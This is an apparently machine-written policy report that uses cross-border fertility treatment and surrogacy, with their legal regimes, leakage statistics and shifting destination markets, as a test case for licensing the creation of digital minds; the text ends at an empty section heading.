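# Reproductive Tourism and Regulatory Arbitrage as a Test for Licensing Digital Mind Creation

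## Fertility licences, travel abroad and proposals to license digital minds

Cross-border reproductive care is travel to another country for fertility treatment, donor sperm or eggs, or surrogacy. It is commonly called "reproductive tourism", a name some patients and scholars reject because it suggests a holiday. *Navigating Structural Tensions* draws on the work of Inhorn and Patrizio, who speak of "reproductive exile" instead. People travel for lower prices, for better clinics, or to get round the law by obtaining in another state what their own has refused. Governments have tried for decades to stop, shape or accommodate this last kind of travel.

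A state that wanted to license the creation of digital minds would face the same problem. A digital mind is a computer-based system that merits moral consideration for its own sake, and a developer who cannot get permission to create one in one country could rent computers in another. As of October 2026, no country appears to have such a licence in force, so nobody can observe how developers respond to one. There is a long record of people leaving a jurisdiction to have children elsewhere, but claims about digital minds have to rely on argument, proposals and what states have learned from controlling computing hardware.

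### Fertility treatment and the UK licence

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is fertilisation in a laboratory. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics in the United Kingdom, describes the usual course. The woman takes hormones so that her ovaries produce several eggs, which the clinic collects and mixes with sperm. The embryos develop for two to six days, and an embryologist then picks the strongest and transfers it to the womb.

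Donors supply sperm or eggs (gametes) to patients who have none they can use, and to single women and same-sex couples, who need at least one gamete from someone else. The child then has a genetic parent outside the family, which is why fertility laws deal so much with donors' consent, payment and records.

In surrogacy a woman carries a child for other people, the intended parents. She may use her own egg, or a clinic may transfer an embryo made from other people's gametes. The arrangement is commercial if she receives more than her costs and altruistic if she does not. According to the UK government guidance *The surrogacy pathway*, intended parents should expect to pay no more than reasonable expenses. HFEA's *Surrogacy a factsheet* explains that the surrogate is the child's legal mother at birth. She remains so until a court makes a parental order in favour of the intended parents.

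The UK's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* (1990) prohibits anyone from creating an embryo outside the human body without a licence. It also requires a licence to store gametes or to treat a woman with donor eggs or sperm. Eggs and sperm placed in a woman must come from ovaries and testes and have unaltered DNA, though regulations may make an exception for techniques against serious mitochondrial disease. No licence can authorise anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak, an early line of cells, appears. The Act deems this to happen within fourteen days, not counting time in storage.

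The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* also sets conditions for clinics. Most licensed work must take place at named premises under a named supervisor, the "person responsible". Inspectors may enter the premises and observe the work. Nobody may pay for gametes or embryos unless the HFEA's directions authorise it. Before treating a woman, the clinic must take account of the welfare of any child who may be born as a result, including the child's need for "supportive parenting".

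New clinics receive a two-year licence and established ones up to four years, according to the HFEA's *How we regulate*, although the HFEA's *State of the fertility sector 2021-2022* gives five years as the legal maximum. The HFEA inspects clinics at least every two years, sometimes without warning, and a committee can vary, suspend or revoke a licence. Carrying out licensable treatment without a licence is an offence, with a maximum prison term of ten years according to the government's page *Human fertilisation and embryology licence*.

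These rules apply to a clinic at a specific address, so a clinic with two sites needs two licences. Patients do not need a licence, and national authorities regulate clinics in Prague or Athens. UK law covers gametes and embryos that licensed clinics import or export, but the HFEA does not regulate treatment that a doctor abroad gives a British patient.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity in a jurisdiction whose rules suit it while enjoying the result elsewhere. For example, Australian law permits only altruistic surrogacy, and few women offer it. *Navigating Structural Tensions* reports that many intended parents therefore look for a surrogate at home first and then go abroad, lately to the United States, Ukraine and Kenya. The surrogacy takes place under foreign law, although the family lives in Australia.

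Travellers can also split an arrangement across several countries, so that no single regulator necessarily sees all of it. *Commercial Surrogacy*, an overview of the field, describes how a male couple could obtain eggs from donors in South Africa, have the IVF and find the surrogate in Georgia, where prices are attractive, and fly her to the United States for the birth.

Leakage, the share of a regulated activity that moves abroad, is hard to measure. According to *ART in Europe, 2019*, thirteen countries reported 33,003 cross-border treatment cycles for 2019, but the data on where the patients came from were too poor to use.

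### Digital minds, weights and compute

This report's definition of a digital mind follows *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, in which the philosopher Bradford Saad ties moral consideration to a system's potential for mental states that matter morally, such as suffering. Experts disagree on whether any current system qualifies.

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy or send. To run the model, someone has to load the file onto suitable chips and start it, which is called instantiation. The same file can start one running copy or a hundred thousand. The chips and data centres are known as compute. A developer can own compute or rent it from a cloud provider, and the rented machines may be in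 a different country from the developer. Training, storage and running can therefore be divided among countries as easily as the stages of a surrogacy, and probably more easily, since nobody has to travel.

A licence would have to specify when creation happens. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) "very tentatively" suggest that an AI's creators include both its original developer and whoever causes a particular instance to exist, and that both have a duty to consider its welfare if it meets the threshold for moral status. They also hold that two runs of the same program yield twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. If they are right, a licence for training alone would leave most of what matters morally unregulated. UK fertility law handles a similar sequence by regulating the making, storing and use of embryos as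 separate acts, but an embryo becomes one child, or occasionally two, while a single weights file can be used to run any number of instances.

### Who wants to restrict creation, and why

Saad distinguishes three possible aims of governance. Preventive governance would stop digital minds from coming into existence. Protective governance would shield existing ones from mistreatment, such as pointless suffering or arbitrary destruction. Integrative governance would give them a place in society, perhaps with rights to own property, make contracts or vote. He does not propose a licence, but one could serve either of the first two aims. An authority that refused every application would serve the preventive aim, while one that granted licences subject to welfare conditions would come closer to serving the protective aim.

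Saad argues for prevention because people who created digital minds soon would probably mistreat them. He also argues that highly capable digital minds would force a choice between respecting their interests and keeping them under the controls that protect humans, and that prevention might be a workable compromise between people who worry about digital minds and people who have no concern for them. In *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, he adds that these reasons may stop applying, so prevention should end when conditions change. The conditions he is considering for ending it include reliable ways of monitoring an AI system's welfare, sufficient agreement among experts about which systems are digital minds, and institutions able to protect digital minds, but he has not settled on which to adopt.

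Some want a firmer stop, such as the decades-long moratorium that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Supporters of a ban often point out that a government can lift it later but cannot easily undo the creation of a large population of minds. The reply, made in a reader's comment under Saad's first post, is that digital minds might well have good lives, in which case waiting also has a moral downside. How much weight this reply deserves depends on whether one thinks it is a loss when a happy being never comes to exist, and philosophers disagree about that even for humans.

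Bostrom and Shulman hold that superintelligent digital minds should be created and allowed to thrive, but they want the creation of digital minds regulated. They reason that human parents usually care about their children, while a firm that copies minds for profit may not, so AI reproduction needs rules against creating minds that would not have adequately good lives. They also worry that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either restrict the copying or give up one person, one vote in its present form. They want society to monitor computers that could house such minds, even privately owned ones. Their approach is close in spirit to the UK fertility regime, under which clinics create embryos every day and must think about the child first.

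The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March 2026. The institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations among the backers of the declaration's 33 principles. One principle rules out legal personhood for AI and includes the sentence "AI systems should not be designed such that they deserve personhood."

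A forum commentary, *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, interprets this principle as a call not to build sentient AI, because a sentient system would deserve personhood. That inference is hasty, since most people believe a mouse can suffer but few believe it deserves personhood. A system with a mouse's capacity for pain would be a digital mind and would still satisfy the principle. Another passage in the declaration is closer to a licensing proposal. It calls for review before development, with real power to prohibit, of highly autonomous systems whose controllability is not obvious, but it addresses human control and not the system's own welfare.

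### Is there anything to license?

Sceptics reject all these proposals because they think no computer program can be a digital mind. If they are right, a licensing authority would be searching data centres for something that cannot exist, and developers would pay for the search. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. Bostrom and Shulman cite his view and reject it. They think the right computation could be conscious on silicon, and they say it is "not obvious" whether present or near-term systems are conscious to some degree. Their examples include GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Current systems are more capable, but this does not settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether any computation is sufficient for a mind. The 2026 forum commentary on the declaration also leaves the question open, saying that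 sentience could, for all its author knows, emerge from current or future designs.

Much public scepticism is instead about legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties. *Tool or Colleague* recounts that when a European resolution raised the possibility of "electronic persons", hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against it, and later EU proposals left the idea out. Some US states grant legal personhood to embryos but deny it to AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, finds that legislators base personhood on human genetics, and objects that this cannot explain why corporations are legal persons. None of this shows that digital minds do not exist, since companies have legal personhood without feeling anything and animals can suffer without having it.

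Uncertainty does not rule out a licence either. The UK licenses the creation of embryos even though people disagree deeply about their moral status. It can do so because the requirement for a licence depends on a physical fact. An inspector can establish that an egg is undergoing fertilisation in a dish, and can count fourteen days, without taking a view on what we owe an embryo.

Nobody has an equivalent for digital minds. A regulator would have to choose a stand-in, such as the amount of compute, the system's design, or a list of features thought to indicate a mind. Saad warns that penalising such indicators would tempt developers to hide them, or to remove them while leaving the morally relevant features in place. This looks like a more basic problem than foreign travel, since it would remain even if every country adopted the licence.

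Lawmakers have so far taken a different approach from licensing. Several US state legislatures have considered bills against AI personhood, some of which declare that AI systems cannot be conscious. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* advises legislators to avoid strong commitments on personhood for now. A statute declaring that AI cannot be conscious would be hard to reconcile with a creation licence, because the licence would regulate conscious AI, which the statute declares impossible.

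### Where a licence can act

If a state requires a licence to create digital minds, a developer it turns down may try to create one abroad. An ordinary licensing offence covers only what happens on home territory, so to prosecute the developer the state would need an extraterritorial offence, a crime under home law that a resident or citizen can commit while in another country. It would then have to find out what the developer did there.

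A home state can also enforce its rules through suppliers. In fertility these are clinics, gamete banks and agencies. For digital minds they would be chip makers, data centres, cloud providers and whoever holds the model weights. Suppliers are fewer than customers and easier to inspect, but a home state has little power over those that do no business within its borders.

A third opportunity comes at recognition, when the home state is asked to accept a legal status that arose abroad. The standard example is parenthood after surrogacy. According to *The surrogacy pathway*, an English family court judge who considers a parental order will examine all payments to the surrogate. By then a child needs parents, so a refusal is hard to justify. Officials would be in a comparable position if someone created a digital mind abroad and copied it into the country, and they would also have to deal with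 its undefined legal status.

Finally, the state can seek agreement with other countries so that developers have nowhere more convenient to go. Surrogacy rules require agreement with the countries where clinics and surrogates are available, while rules on digital minds require it with the countries that have compute to rent. If a single large country with compute stayed out, that could be enough to let developers keep avoiding the licence.

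## Why people go abroad for treatment, and how many do

A couple deciding whether to seek treatment abroad face a choice that comes down to a sum:

*Gain from going = value of what is available abroad − value of what is available at home − extra price − travel and search costs − expected penalty − expected cost of non-recognition*

If the result is above zero, they do better by going. Few people work it out this way, but listing the reasons as separate terms makes them harder to confuse. A home state that wants fewer people to leave has to change at least one of those terms.

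The value of going abroad depends on the chance of a child, how soon the child might come, and the terms, so it can include more than escaping a ban. For *Learning from cross-border reproduction*, a study of Australians who travel, Jackson, Millbank and colleagues (2017) interviewed 55 people, 28 of whom had gone abroad for treatment or surrogacy themselves. One woman, "Beth", went to California after a surrogacy arrangement in Australia failed. She valued the Californian agency's help, and she thought unpaid surrogacy within a family put pressure on people because relatives hinted that someone ought to volunteer. For someone with this view, paying a surrogate is part of what makes the foreign option better.

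Even under a ban, people usually still have options of some value at home, because they can adopt, wait, or decide to live without children. Where treatment is legal, a long queue reduces its value, since a donor egg in three years is worth much less to a woman of 41 than one this spring. Millbank (2015), in *Responsive Regulation of Cross Border Assisted Reproduction*, notes that donor shortages in Australia fall hardest on single women, older women and ethnic minorities, and that some of them may be able to have a child only by going abroad.

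The extra price is the foreign price minus the home price, and it can be negative. Americans have gone to India and Mexico because surrogacy was cheaper there. The Australian government subsidises IVF heavily, and in a 2014 survey that Millbank describes, Australians seldom gave cost as a main reason for going abroad.

People who go abroad for treatment have to pay for flights, take time off work and find a clinic they can trust. Social media have made the search easier. Jackson and colleagues found that Facebook groups and other online sources had become travellers' main source of information, and many people therefore bypass their doctors at home.

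The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. Some of the people Jackson and colleagues interviewed knew of the legal restrictions but treated them as technicalities, since others had already come home with babies. The expected harm from non-recognition is likewise the chance that the home state refuses to accept the new family, multiplied by the harm this would do. In the UK, that chance is small where payment is the only problem. According to DMH Stallard's *Landmark High Court Judgment Clarifies Approach To International Surrogacy Cases* (2026), no court has ever refused a parental order because of the amount the parents paid.

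A ban on a fertility treatment may lead some couples to go abroad, while others stay home without a child because they have less money or are more afraid of prosecution. A government therefore cannot tell how many people its law affects by counting those who travel.

### The six-country survey

In 2010, Shenfield and colleagues published the best-known attempt to count European patients who go abroad for treatment. They worked for a task force of the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE), the professional society for fertility specialists. Forty-six clinics volunteered in six countries that attract foreign patients: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland. Over one month, the clinics collected 1,230 forms from patients who had come from abroad.

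According to an ESHRE fact sheet, about two-thirds of these patients came from Italy (31%), Germany (14%), the Netherlands (12%) and France (9%). Their reasons differed by nationality. Legal reasons were the most common among patients from Germany (80%), Norway (72%), Italy (71%), France (65%) and Sweden (57%). British patients more often cited poor access to treatment at home (34%). This fits the laws of the time. Italy restricted donor eggs and sperm and Germany restricted embryo storage, while the UK allowed most treatments but had long waits for donors.

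The survey could reach only people who had already travelled, so its percentages do not show what share of Germans with fertility problems went abroad because of German law.

Course slides from ESHRE (2019) show how the estimate of 11,000 to 14,000 patients a year was calculated. The 1,230 forms collected in a month imply 12,000 to 15,000 treatment cycles a year. Doubling this, presumably to allow for clinics that did not take part, gives at least 24,000 to 30,000 cycles. Dividing by an assumed two cycles per patient for IVF or similar treatment, or three for insemination, gives the number of patients. The forms are data, but the doubling and the cycles per patient are assumptions, and changing either would change the estimate.

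The estimate covers only those six destinations, yet Jackson and colleagues quote it for Europe as a whole, as does *Commercial Surrogacy*. In a press release on Medical Xpress (2010), the head of Fertility Europe, an umbrella group for patient associations, gives a larger estimate of 30,000 couples crossing European borders each year. That figure may include an allowance for the other countries. It also equals the top of Shenfield's range for cycles, so someone may have counted treatments as couples.

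### Why there is no better count

ESHRE was still using the 2010 estimate in its teaching in 2019 because nothing better had replaced it. Many national registries record each treatment cycle but not the patient's home country, and European totals depend heavily on which countries report. In *ART in Europe, 2017*, eight countries reported 16,733 cross-border cycles, and thirteen countries reported 33,003 for 2019. These totals can't be compared directly because the Czech Republic and Greece are included only in 2019, and Denmark only in 2017. Both totals omit Belgium, which ESHRE names with Spain as the most visited country in Europe.

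The reasons patients gave are just as unstable. In *ART in Europe, 2019*, 43.0% had travelled for cheaper treatment, up from 25.0% the year before, and the share whose treatment was illegal at home fell from 21.1% to 13.8%. Patients' motives are unlikely to have changed so much in a year, and a change in who reported is more likely. The drop from the much higher figures of 2010 to 13.8% is therefore not good evidence that law now matters less.

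Home countries cannot easily supply the missing data. A patient who finds a clinic in Alicante through Facebook may never tell a doctor at home, and one who comes back without a pregnancy may leave no record.

### Australia: one numerator and two denominators

Overseas surrogacy is easier to count than egg donation because the baby needs papers to come home, but the early Australian figures were still poor. Millbank explains that officials usually noticed a surrogacy case only when a citizenship application revealed it, for example through a birth certificate that named two men. The immigration department knew of just over 420 applications involving surrogacy for 2008 to 2012. A parents' group that asked foreign clinics and agencies for their records counted 276 surrogacy births to Australians in 2010/11 alone.

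The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), which advises the federal government, has since reviewed the country's surrogacy laws. According to HeadTopics' *Australian Law Reform Commission Recommends National Surrogacy Framework With Compensation*, a partly machine-written digest of press reports on the review, overseas surrogacy births rose from 246 in 2015 to 375 in 2024, an increase of 52%. The ALRC's *Surrogacy Discussion Paper Explainer* (2025) gives a slightly lower estimate of 361 for the financial year 2023–24.

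Leakage is the number of births abroad divided by all surrogacy births, at home and abroad. The births at home are hard to count. The law firm Page Provan's *More Australian Surrogacy Births in Australia than in the US in 2023* takes a figure of 84 for the year to June 2023 from the registry of fertility treatment. Progress Educational Trust's *Australia stands to benefit from surrogacy law review* gives an estimate of 130 to 150 a year.

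| Births abroad | Births at home | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 375 (2024) | 84 (year to June 2023) | 82% |
| 375 (2024) | 130 (estimate) | 74% |
| 375 (2024) | 150 (estimate) | 71% |
| 236 (2023) | 84 (year to June 2023) | 74% |

Leakage ranges from 71.4% to 81.7%, depending on which domestic figure is used. The registry figure is probably too low because it covers only gestational surrogacy, in which a clinic transfers an embryo. BioEdge's *There are no baby farms Down Under* makes the same point about an earlier registry count, which left out births arranged without an IVF clinic. The higher estimate may be based on practitioners' experience. Jefford (2025), a surrogacy lawyer, told the ALRC that she advises on more than 140 domestic arrangements a year, but not every arrangement leads to a birth.

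The last row of the table uses Page Provan's figure of 236 overseas births for 2023, which is closer in time to the 84 births at home. This lowers leakage to 74%, so matching the periods affects the result about as much as the choice of denominator. In every version of the calculation, most Australian surrogacy births happen abroad, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

The share of births taking place abroad fell even as their number rose by half. Registered births at home grew faster than births abroad, from 27 in 2014 to 84 in 2023. Comparing the 27 with the 246 overseas births of 2015 gives leakage of about 90%, which later fell to 82% by the same method. A government worried about the women and children involved overseas would care about the number of births abroad.

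The ALRC's *Enhancing Responsible Access* (2026) reports that around 80% of Australian surrogacy arrangements are overseas and finds that barriers in Australian law are "likely contributing" to this. The commission is right to be cautious, because the birth figures don't show how many people went abroad because of the law and how many would have preferred a foreign agency anyway.

### The United Kingdom: three counts that disagree

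British surrogacy figures come from parental orders. POST's *Surrogacy in the UK*, a briefing from Parliament's science office, puts the number granted at around 500 a year and warns that no dataset covers all surrogacy. The Week's *The growing debate over surrogacy laws in the UK* reports 758 applications in the year to March 2026, up from 399 in 2016, and also cites a Guardian figure of more than 980 for 2025.

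These figures include babies born in the UK, because intended parents need a parental order whether the surrogacy took place there or abroad. Cafcass, which represents children in English family courts, gives a better breakdown. It recorded 357 applications in 2025 for babies born abroad and 139 for babies born in the UK, according to Scottish Legal News' *Concern over British single men pursuing surrogacy abroad*. The data was obtained by Surrogacy Concern, a campaign group that wants Britain to stop people going abroad for surrogacy. Births abroad made up 72% of these applications, while the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* puts the share at around half.

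Sources disagree about whether British surrogacy is still growing. The press figures suggest that it doubled in ten years, and the law firm Louisa Ghevaert Associates sees a rising trend in the Cafcass data over the decade, with applications by gay male couples almost tripling. But Progress Educational Trust's *Surrogacy in the UK* reports that researchers who counted the orders courts granted describe annual numbers as "relatively static".

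Some of these figures count orders and others count applications, and they cover different periods. Even allowing for this, the gap for 2025 is large. Cafcass's two figures add up to 496, while the Guardian's total is over 980. Progress Educational Trust's *Experts call for review of UK surrogacy law* treats the 980 as a count of babies. The Guardian's total is almost exactly twice 496, so it could count applicants rather than applications, since couples apply together, but this is a guess.

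### What happens when the home law changes

If a ban causes travel, lifting it should reduce travel. Italy and France have both loosened their laws, and in principle researchers can study each change as a natural experiment.

Italy's Law 40 of 2004 banned donor eggs and sperm. It also limited doctors to three embryos per cycle and required them to transfer all of them at once. Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit in 2009 and the donor ban in 2014, but single women and same-sex couples remained excluded from treatment. In the 2010 survey, Italians were the largest national group among patients at the foreign clinics, and most of them gave legal reasons for travelling. This is good evidence that Law 40 led people to go abroad, but it does not show how many, partly because there was no reliable count from before the law. Pennings (2009) notes that some of the Italian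 data came from the campaign against Law 40, and campaigners had a reason to look for a large number.

There is no comparable survey from after the 2014 ruling that ended the donor ban. *Cross-border reproductive healthcare attitudes and behaviours among women living in Florence, Italy* states that the number of women in Italy seeking reproductive care abroad has increased. The 30 women interviewed for the study in 2018 still described limited access in Italy as a reason to go abroad for care. None of them had travelled for treatment, so the interviews are evidence about attitudes and cannot confirm the increase.

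Travel could well have continued after the ruling, because legalizing egg donation does not by itself supply donors. The value of what is available at home rises only when a clinic can provide the treatment. The ruling also did not help the groups that Italian law still excluded.

France opened treatment with donor sperm to single women and female couples in August 2021. Before that, they had to go abroad, often to Belgium or Spain. Fewer would be expected to travel now, but this is hard to check with the European registries. Their data on patients' countries of origin were unusable for both 2017 and 2019, which leaves no baseline, and the pandemic disrupted travel just before the law changed. The reform also increased the number of women waiting for donor sperm in France, so some may still go abroad to avoid the wait.

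Accurate counts of travel before and after a reform would not be enough to show its effect either. Travel might fall because treatment became cheaper at home or more expensive abroad, and if it rose, it might have risen faster without the reform. Researchers would need to compare the country with a similar one that kept its ban. They would also have to account for patients who would never have travelled but seek treatment at home after liberalisation. These patients add to treatment at home, so the leakage rate falls even if every former traveller still goes abroad.

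### Liberalising at home

Many specialists favour liberalisation despite the thin evidence. *Attitudes toward Regulations of Reproductive Care in the European Union* reports that an ESHRE task force recommended in 2008 that countries adopt less restrictive rules so that fewer patients have to travel. The ALRC wants to keep the ban on commercial surrogacy but let surrogates recover all their costs and receive a capped monthly payment for the burdens of pregnancy. Intended parents in approved domestic arrangements would be the legal parents from birth. Each change would make domestic surrogacy more attractive. Research that the Progress Educational Trust cites suggests that improving the domestic option is the right approach, since most Australian intended parents would prefer to stay but find the domestic process too long and complex.

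British experience suggests that legalising surrogacy does not by itself stop people from going abroad for it. It is legal in the UK, yet most parental order applications concern births abroad, according to Cafcass figures. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that intended parents go overseas because of the availability of surrogates, easier arrangements and greater certainty. In 2023 the Law Commission proposed making intended parents the legal parents from birth in the UK too, but the government has said the reform is not a priority. Critics quoted in The Week say that a surrogate must be able to change her mind, and that simpler paperwork might lead more Britons to use poor women abroad as surrogates.

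How much a state gives up by liberalising also depends on why it had the rule. If it banned a treatment for safety, it gives up little by allowing supervised clinics instead. But if it thought the practice itself was wrong, liberalising reduces travel by permitting at home the very practice the rule was meant to prevent.

An authority that licenses digital minds would face the same choice. If it aims to protect welfare, it could speed up its decisions or drop expensive conditions that protect nobody, which would give developers less reason to leave. An authority that aims to prevent digital minds from existing would not have this option, because any licence it granted to keep a developer at home would defeat that aim.

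### The same sum for a developer

No developer has yet needed a licence to create a digital mind, so what follows is argument. A developer deciding whether to work under another country's rules would weigh the same factors as a patient, but several would be larger or smaller. The developer need not travel, go through a pregnancy or find a surrogate.

The larger difference is that a family pays its travel, search and legal costs for each attempt at a child, while a developer can pay once and run many copies. If *n* is the number of copies, the sum becomes:

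*Gain = n × (value per copy abroad − value per copy at home − extra price per copy) − set-up cost − expected penalty − expected cost of non-recognition*

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that each copy abroad does work worth $1,500, the best system the developer may run at home without a licence does work worth $500, and foreign machines cost $100 more per copy. The developer then gains $900 per copy by going abroad. If setting up abroad costs $500,000, and the expected penalty and the expected cost of non-recognition are $200,000 each, fixed costs total $900,000 and the developer breaks even at 1,000 copies. With 100,000 copies, the fixed costs are $9 a copy and the net gain is $89.1 million. Obstacles that would stop many families hardly matter at that scale, unless the penalty also grows with the number of copies.

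A researcher who wants to study a single conscious system is more like the intended parents. The fixed costs can't be spread over many copies, so going abroad would make sense only if the project were worth more than $900,000 to the researcher.

The example also gives a reason to expect less leakage than in fertility care. Intended parents want a child, and nothing else they can get at home is a close substitute. A firm that wants software to answer customers' letters may not care whether the software is a digital mind. If an unlicensed system at home did work worth $1,400 instead of $500, the gain per copy in the example would be zero, and the firm would have no reason to leave, however cheap leaving was. Nobody knows whether the features that make a system a digital mind also make it more useful. If they do, leakage could be severe, and if they do not, licensing might prevent it better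 than surrogacy law has.

Politicians already expect some AI developers to work from other countries. In 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended safety requirements for the most advanced AI, and Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that labs training their models offshore could meet those requirements through an international network of AI safety institutes. The committee also wants to license large data centres under standards for things like power, water and location, but neither proposal concerns digital minds.

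Leakage would be even harder to measure for digital minds than for babies, because a copy running in a foreign data centre needs no papers, while a baby born abroad eventually needs a passport. Regulators would also have to agree on what to count. If nine developers hold licences at home and run 1,000 copies each, while a tenth has gone abroad and runs 91,000, leakage is 10% by developers and 91% by copies. On Bostrom and Shulman's view that each extra run adds as much experience as the first, the second figure matters more, but a regulator at home would find it harder to obtain.

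## What happens when a destination country closes its market

A ban at home sends people abroad only if another country will take them, and destination countries can change their laws too. Since 2012 several Asian countries have closed their surrogacy markets to foreigners, and each time the agencies have moved to other countries. Nishitani's *Surrogacy Under the Shadow of Globalization* traces the legal changes. Pande's *Mapping Global Surrogacy* (2025) draws on 17 years of fieldwork to follow the agencies and intermediaries, whom she calls "care brokers".

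### From India to Laos

India became the first large low-cost destination in the early 2000s. According to Nishitani, surrogacy there cost $25,000 to $45,000, compared with $100,000 to $225,000 in the United States, and clinics had only non-binding guidelines. The legal risks became public in 2008, when a Japanese couple divorced before their surrogate gave birth to a girl, Manji, whom neither India nor Japan would accept as a citizen. In 2012 the home ministry limited surrogacy to married heterosexual couples. In November 2015 the government banned commercial surrogacy and excluded all foreigners, and in 2021 parliament passed a statute that did the same.

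Pande cites estimates that the Indian market was worth $2.5 billion by 2012 and produced about 25,000 births a year, half of them for foreign clients. That comes to $100,000 a birth, more than twice the top price Nishitani gives, so one of the figures is probably wrong or covers more than surrogacy.

Thailand took in many of the gay couples whom India turned away in 2012, and agencies in Bangkok were soon arranging several hundred births a year for foreigners. In 2014 newspapers around the world reported that an Australian couple had taken home a healthy twin girl and abandoned her brother Gammy, who had Down's syndrome. Nishitani notes that this story later turned out to be wrong, because the surrogate had kept Gammy out of attachment to the twins. The same year, Thai police raided the Bangkok flat of a Japanese businessman who had commissioned 16 babies, and found nine infants with nine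 nannies. In February 2015 Thailand passed a law that allows only unpaid surrogacy by a relative, for married heterosexual couples with at least one Thai partner.

Clinics then moved to Nepal, which allowed surrogacy as long as the surrogate was not Nepalese. Most of the surrogates were Indian. In April 2015 an earthquake left many of these women stranded while Israel evacuated the intended parents and babies. Nepal stopped issuing exit permits for babies born to surrogates after 25 August 2015. Nishitani and Pande attribute Nepal's boom to the Indian and Thai bans. But Nepal closed its market about three months before India excluded all foreigners, so its clients were more likely people whom India had refused since 2012 and Thailand since February 2015.

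Cambodia, which offered visas on arrival and had no clear law on surrogacy, became the next destination. Surrogates travelled there from Vietnam, Laos, Thailand and India, and Nishitani describes poor food and hygiene in the houses where they lived. On 31 October 2016, about fourteen months after Nepal closed, the health ministry declared surrogacy illegal under rules on donated organs and cells. Women were already pregnant, so the government let them hand over the babies without prosecution until 8 January 2018. Agencies turned to Laos, where the law is unclear. Pande counts four agencies and two IVF clinics there.

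### Ukraine, Georgia and the newer destinations

Georgia legalised commercial surrogacy in 1997 and Ukraine in 2002, so neither opened its market to attract clients leaving Asia. Both name the intended parents on the birth certificate, which makes them more predictable than Nepal or Cambodia was.

By 2022 Ukraine had the world's second-largest surrogacy market, according to Pande. The Ukrainian MP Serhiy Kuzminykh told Левченко, in the interview *Сурогатне материнство не може перетворюватися на неконтрольований бізнес*, that surrogates had 6,599 babies between 2015 and April 2020. Of these, 6,126 had foreign parents, or roughly 1,150 a year. Pande also quotes an estimate of $1.5 billion in annual foreign revenue. That would be about $1.3 million per birth, so the estimate cannot be for surrogacy alone.

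Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 made Ukraine dangerous, but the surrogacy market survived. Agencies moved some surrogates to safer countries, while many clients chose Georgia. Ukrainian MP Kuzminykh now wants to close the market. Interfax-Ukraine's *MP Kuzminykh proposes restricting certain assisted reproductive technology for foreigners* reports that his bills of August 2026 would reserve surrogacy for couples with at least one Ukrainian partner and three years' residence. Anyone who arranged it for foreigners would face prison.

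A second pair of bills, registered on 1 December, would stop Ukrainian women from acting as surrogates for couples that include a foreigner. Foreigners could still bring a surrogate from abroad to a Ukrainian clinic, according to Фокус's *До 5 років за одну процедуру*. The sponsor argues that foreigners can outbid Ukrainian couples at a time when deaths far exceed births. Like Nepal's old rule, the bills would protect local women while letting clinics keep their foreign customers.

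Georgia's surrogacy market has grown quickly. The head of the Georgian parliament's health committee, quoted in Грузия Online's *С 2012 года в Грузии методом суррогации родилось около 13 100 детей*, says that surrogates have had about 13,100 babies since 2012 and that the number of such children crossing the border rose from under 400 in 2019 to nearly 3,000 in 2026. Avvenire's *La Georgia prova a bandire la maternità surrogata (che sta dilagando)* (2026) reports just under 4,700 births for 2017 to 2024 and a clientele that is 98% foreign. Both totals can be right only if about 8,400 babies were born outside those eight years, which is hard to believe because the early market was small.

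Georgia's government announced in 2023 that it would bar foreigners from surrogacy starting in January 2024. Parliament never passed the bill, and Грузия Online's *Срок пересмотра ограничительного закона о суррогатном материнстве в Грузии будет вновь продлен* (2026) reports that parliament extended its review to June 2026. In late November 2026 the ruling party announced a complete ban, which would also apply to Georgians. Стандарт's *Грузия готви пълна забрана на сурогатното майчинство. Премиерът посочи причината* quotes the prime minister as saying that surrogacy exploits women no matter how a state regulates it. Opposition politicians and fertility doctors replied that the ban would push Georgian couples abroad. Pande reports that agencies were already building up business in Albania in 2024 in case Georgia closed.

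Mexico's rules vary by state. Tabasco had allowed surrogacy since 1997 and attracted foreigners until scandals over money, stolen eggs and poor care. Around the start of 2016, the state restricted surrogacy to Mexican couples. In 2021 the Supreme Court opened both paid and unpaid surrogacy to same-sex couples and left the details to the states. Pande lists Colombia and Kenya as legal grey zones, with Kenya active since 2018.

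Cyprus is harder to classify because two authorities run the island. Pande writes that agencies brought Ukrainian surrogates there after the invasion and called their pay reimbursement, since only unpaid surrogacy is legal. Only Turkey recognises Northern Cyprus as a state, and the Republic of Cyprus cannot inspect the clinics there. Pande's profile covers the whole island, and one clinic it lists, Dunya IVF, is in the northern town of Kyrenia.

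| Destination | Latest reported position for foreign clients |
|---|---|
| India | Closed since November 2015 |
| Thailand | Closed since 2015; politicians were debating reopening in 2025 |
| Nepal | Closed since August 2015 |
| Cambodia | Closed since October 2016; some surrogacy continues underground |
| Laos | Available, with unclear law (November 2025) |
| Ukraine | Open to married heterosexual couples; bills to restrict it pending (December 2026) |
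| Georgia | Open to married heterosexual couples; complete ban announced but not passed (November 2026) |
| Mexico | Available in some states (November 2025) |
| Colombia, Kenya | Available, with unclear law (November 2025) |
| Northern Cyprus | Own clinics, outside the Republic's control |

### Did the clients move too?

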